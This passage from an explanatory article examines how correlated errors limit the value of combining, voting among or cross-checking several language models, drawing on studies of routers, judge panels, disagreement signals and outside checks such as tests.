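If s is 5% and e is 20%, the rate is 8.8% for two models, 5.03% for five, and 5% for 67, so a buyer who already compares five models would gain almost nothing from a sixth.

Buyers can estimate the most they could gain from choosing among several models' answers by grading the models on a sample of their own questions. Suppose the best model gets 90% right and all the models miss the same 8%. Choosing among their answers can then add at most 2 percentage points. If the extra models cost more than that gain is worth, the buyer can drop the plan before building anything.

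### Getting close to the limit

Real schemes usually fall well short of the limit. Chen tried four routers on a group of 15 models. The best router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. Another router, GPT-5-mini, read each question and a description of every model's strengths, but sent every question to the same model.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, and on average a group's vote was less accurate than its best member by 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones. When the models were about equally accurate, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

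*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority answer was often a shared mistake.

A model that reads other models' answers and writes a new one can be right even when all the others are wrong. Farmanfarmaian tested this in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), using one small model, Qwen3-4B, on 60 competition mathematics problems. The model was right 15.5% of the time when it read four wrong solutions before answering, and 27.7% of the time when it answered without seeing them.

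The wrong solutions may have misled the model. When it answered wrongly after reading them, its answer matched one of theirs at least 84% of the time. But solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, so the length of the prompt may have contributed. When at least two of the four solutions were right, the model scored 88.7% after reading them and 59.7% when it started from scratch, but a simple vote scored 96.0%. A user doesn't know how many of the solutions are right, so they can't tell which method to use.

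*The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for producing a correct solution from several candidates, including by repairing their mistakes. Farmanfarmaian's model had no such training and might have done better with it.

### How many errors a second model exposes

For two models answering yes-or-no questions, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues applied to false claims gives the rate at which both are wrong:

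both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so comparing them reveals nothing. The share of the better model's errors that the other one exposes is therefore

1 − (both wrong) / (the better model's error rate)

Suppose model A is wrong on 5% of claims and model B on 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of claims, and B exposes 90% of A's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 2.5% of claims, and B exposes only about half of A's errors. At a correlation of about 0.69, the highest possible with these error rates, B is wrong whenever A is and exposes none of A's errors.

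| Per 1,000 claims | Independent errors | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 25 |
| Only A wrong | 45 | 25 |
| Only B wrong | 95 | 75 |
| Chance that A is wrong if they disagree | 32% | 25% |
| Chance that A is wrong if they agree | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The correlation hardly changes what a user learns from disagreement. With or without it, a disputed answer from A is at least five times as likely to be wrong as A's average answer. But the correlation makes agreement much less reassuring. Agreement cuts the chance that A is wrong from 5% to 0.6% if errors are independent, but only to 2.7% if r is 0.3.

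Real pairs of models can do worse than this example. Among the 15 open-weight models whose internal activity Gorbett and colleagues read, the less accurate model in a pair revealed on average only 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but helped little, because about half of the shared errors would have occurred even if the errors had been independent. Individual pairs varied far more than the family averages, and the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A buyer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the models come from different companies.

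Two models can also be wrong in different ways if a question has more than two possible answers. If an event happened in 1910, one model might give the date as 1912 and the other as 1915, and comparing the answers would reveal a problem. The all-wrong rate includes these cases, so it isn't the same as the rate of errors that nobody notices.

### Contradictions that prove a shared error

Measuring r requires an answer key, which a company usually lacks after deploying a model. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove some shared errors without one. They gave each model two claims, exactly one of which had to be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. A tester can establish this without knowing which claim is true.

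The researchers use the term "consistency floor" for the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. It is a lower bound on the rate of shared error. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten pairs, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while the actual rate of shared error is 10%.

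The lower bound excludes the other four because both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, so without an answer key they look the same as those of two correct models. The researchers proved that further counting cannot fix this unless the tester assumes something about which claims are true. The only guaranteed upper bound is the rate at which the models agree, which is far too high to be useful.

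The share of errors that the floor accounts for depends on the models. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. A model trained to be consistent will seldom contradict itself, so the floor can be close to zero even if the model shares many errors with others.

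The method also needs pairs of claims that cannot both be true. "The shop is open on Monday" and "the shop is closed on Tuesday" could both be true, so a model that accepts both has made no mistake. If a program generates faulty pairs like this one, the floor is no longer guaranteed.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Companies often use a panel of models to judge other models' work, hoping that the rest of the panel will outvote one model's mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs in the main test, the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

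Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges (k) with an error correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this number above about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, because their errors became more alike.

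The panel of judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes helped little. Removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

People did better, with ten human answers worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the same group's majority view defined the right answer.

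Some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the items, as Jo and colleagues argued about earlier studies. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time, and human disagreement on the items accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall from that figure. But an item can be hard for models without being hard for people, so human disagreement may not capture the whole effect of difficulty. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the leading models.

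### When disagreement exposes confident errors

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again won't reveal the error. Another model is more likely to answer differently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that, on rough numerical estimates, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two runs of the same model and 0.59 between runs of two different models.

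Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured disagreement without having the second model write an answer. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of that answer. If those probabilities are q₁, q₂, … qₙ, its surprise is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log qₜ)

A one-token answer scores 1.25 if the second model gives it a probability of 80%, and 100 if the probability is 1%. If the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that has learned the correct date will give "1942" a low probability, even if the first model gave it a high one.

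The researchers tested seven small open-weight models in various pairs. They calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, the figure was 0.73 for the second model's surprise and 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. When Qwen checked OLMo, another model of similar size, it was 0.90 for Qwen's surprise and 0.50 for OLMo's own uncertainty.

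The method worked less well elsewhere. On school mathematics problems it scored 0.62, against 0.58 for the model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions without a reference text, the model's own uncertainty did slightly better. For Mistral and Qwen, which were almost equally accurate, the method's score fell to 0.42 on trivia questions with a text, meaning that higher surprise tended to accompany correct answers rather than errors. The researchers attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

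The results depend heavily on how the second model checks the answer. Asking it directly whether the answer was right scored only 0.52 on MMLU, barely better than chance. Having it solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers scored 0.90 on the mathematics problems, but takes more computation than reading an answer once.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares the meaning of whole answers. It estimates a model's uncertainty by adding the model's disagreement with itself to its extra disagreement with other models. If a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.95, its disagreement with itself is 0.05. If their average similarity to other models' answers is only 0.55, the extra disagreement is 0.40 and the total is 0.45. A user who saw only the 0.05 might assume the model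 was right.

In tests of five small models on ten tasks, comparing a model's answers with those of other models revealed the most extra disagreement when the model's own answers agreed with one another but were wrong. Adding this to the disagreement among a model's own answers gave a total that predicted errors better than sampling one model alone, with two answers from each of the five models rather than ten from one. The total helped most on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. On a more open task, such as suggesting a name for a shop, models can disagree without any of them being wrong.

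*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that checking by another company's model worked well. Like the judges that Goel and colleagues tested, models often favoured work that resembled their own. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work and more useful for checking work by models from other families.

### How much agreement is worth

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how often consistent answers are correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate course put the same questions to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times each. On most GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all questions, so high agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Agreement was somewhat more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

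Part of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though with only 48 questions the true drop could be much smaller. Both models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. Because a model will repeat such a habit, its answers will look more certain than they are.

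Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those, about twice as often as expected by chance. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions, so when it agreed with Sonnet or Haiku, their shared answer was wrong between a third and nearly half of the time. The sample is small, and some questions seem to have been ambiguous or to have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

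Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge dissented. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 29. They chose different wrong answers on the other 22, so a user who checked every split verdict would have found those errors.

These results fit together if disagreement and agreement have different uses. When a question has one right answer, disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, which is a good reason to check. Models that agree may both know the answer or may have made the same mistake, so agreement is enough to skip a check when an error would do little harm. A shop could let two models label its product photos and check only the ones they disagree on, but a hospital would be taking a risk if it skipped checking drug doses because two models agreed on them.

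Requiring more models to agree on an answer reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered. Tieman and Markou chose teams of five models for their different writing styles. Under majority vote, these teams gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for equally able teams that answered as many questions. When at least four of the five models had to agree, both kinds of team gave about five wrong answers per 100, and variety in style no longer made a clear difference.

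### Tasks with an outside check

People can check the results of some tasks without relying on another model's opinion. A programmer can run code against tests, and a proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. A lawyer can look up a cited case in court records, and an accountant can compare an invoice with the payment. Forecasts can be checked only after the event.

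An outside check makes the limit of 1 − β much easier to reach, because a user can try each model's program until one passes instead of guessing which model to trust. The check also reveals which questions every model gets wrong. For each of five problems in Chen's programming test, all 18 programs were faulty. A vote would still have picked one of them, but running the tests would have shown that they all failed.

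The check has to test for the intended result. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customers by name, but tests only whether the output is in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer would pass, because an empty list counts as sorted.

Companies may also ask models to write these requirements, and the models' mistakes can match there too. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared incorrect formal descriptions of what programs should do. On one set of programming tasks, two incorrect descriptions had the same meaning 25.2% of the time when written in the same formal language and 21.9% of the time when written in different ones. On a harder set, using different languages reduced the rate from 10.1% to 5.7%.

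When no outside check exists, using different methods of checking can help. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that examines each step of an argument with two models that judged the whole solution. At least one of the three made a mistake on 15 problems, but all three made mistakes on only two of them. Someone would still have to decide which was right on the other 13.

Summaries, business advice and most medical opinions have no quick and complete outside check. For these, a company can have people review all the answers on which its models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. If 2.7% of the agreed answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 94% chance of including at least one error, though the reviewers must still be able to recognise it.
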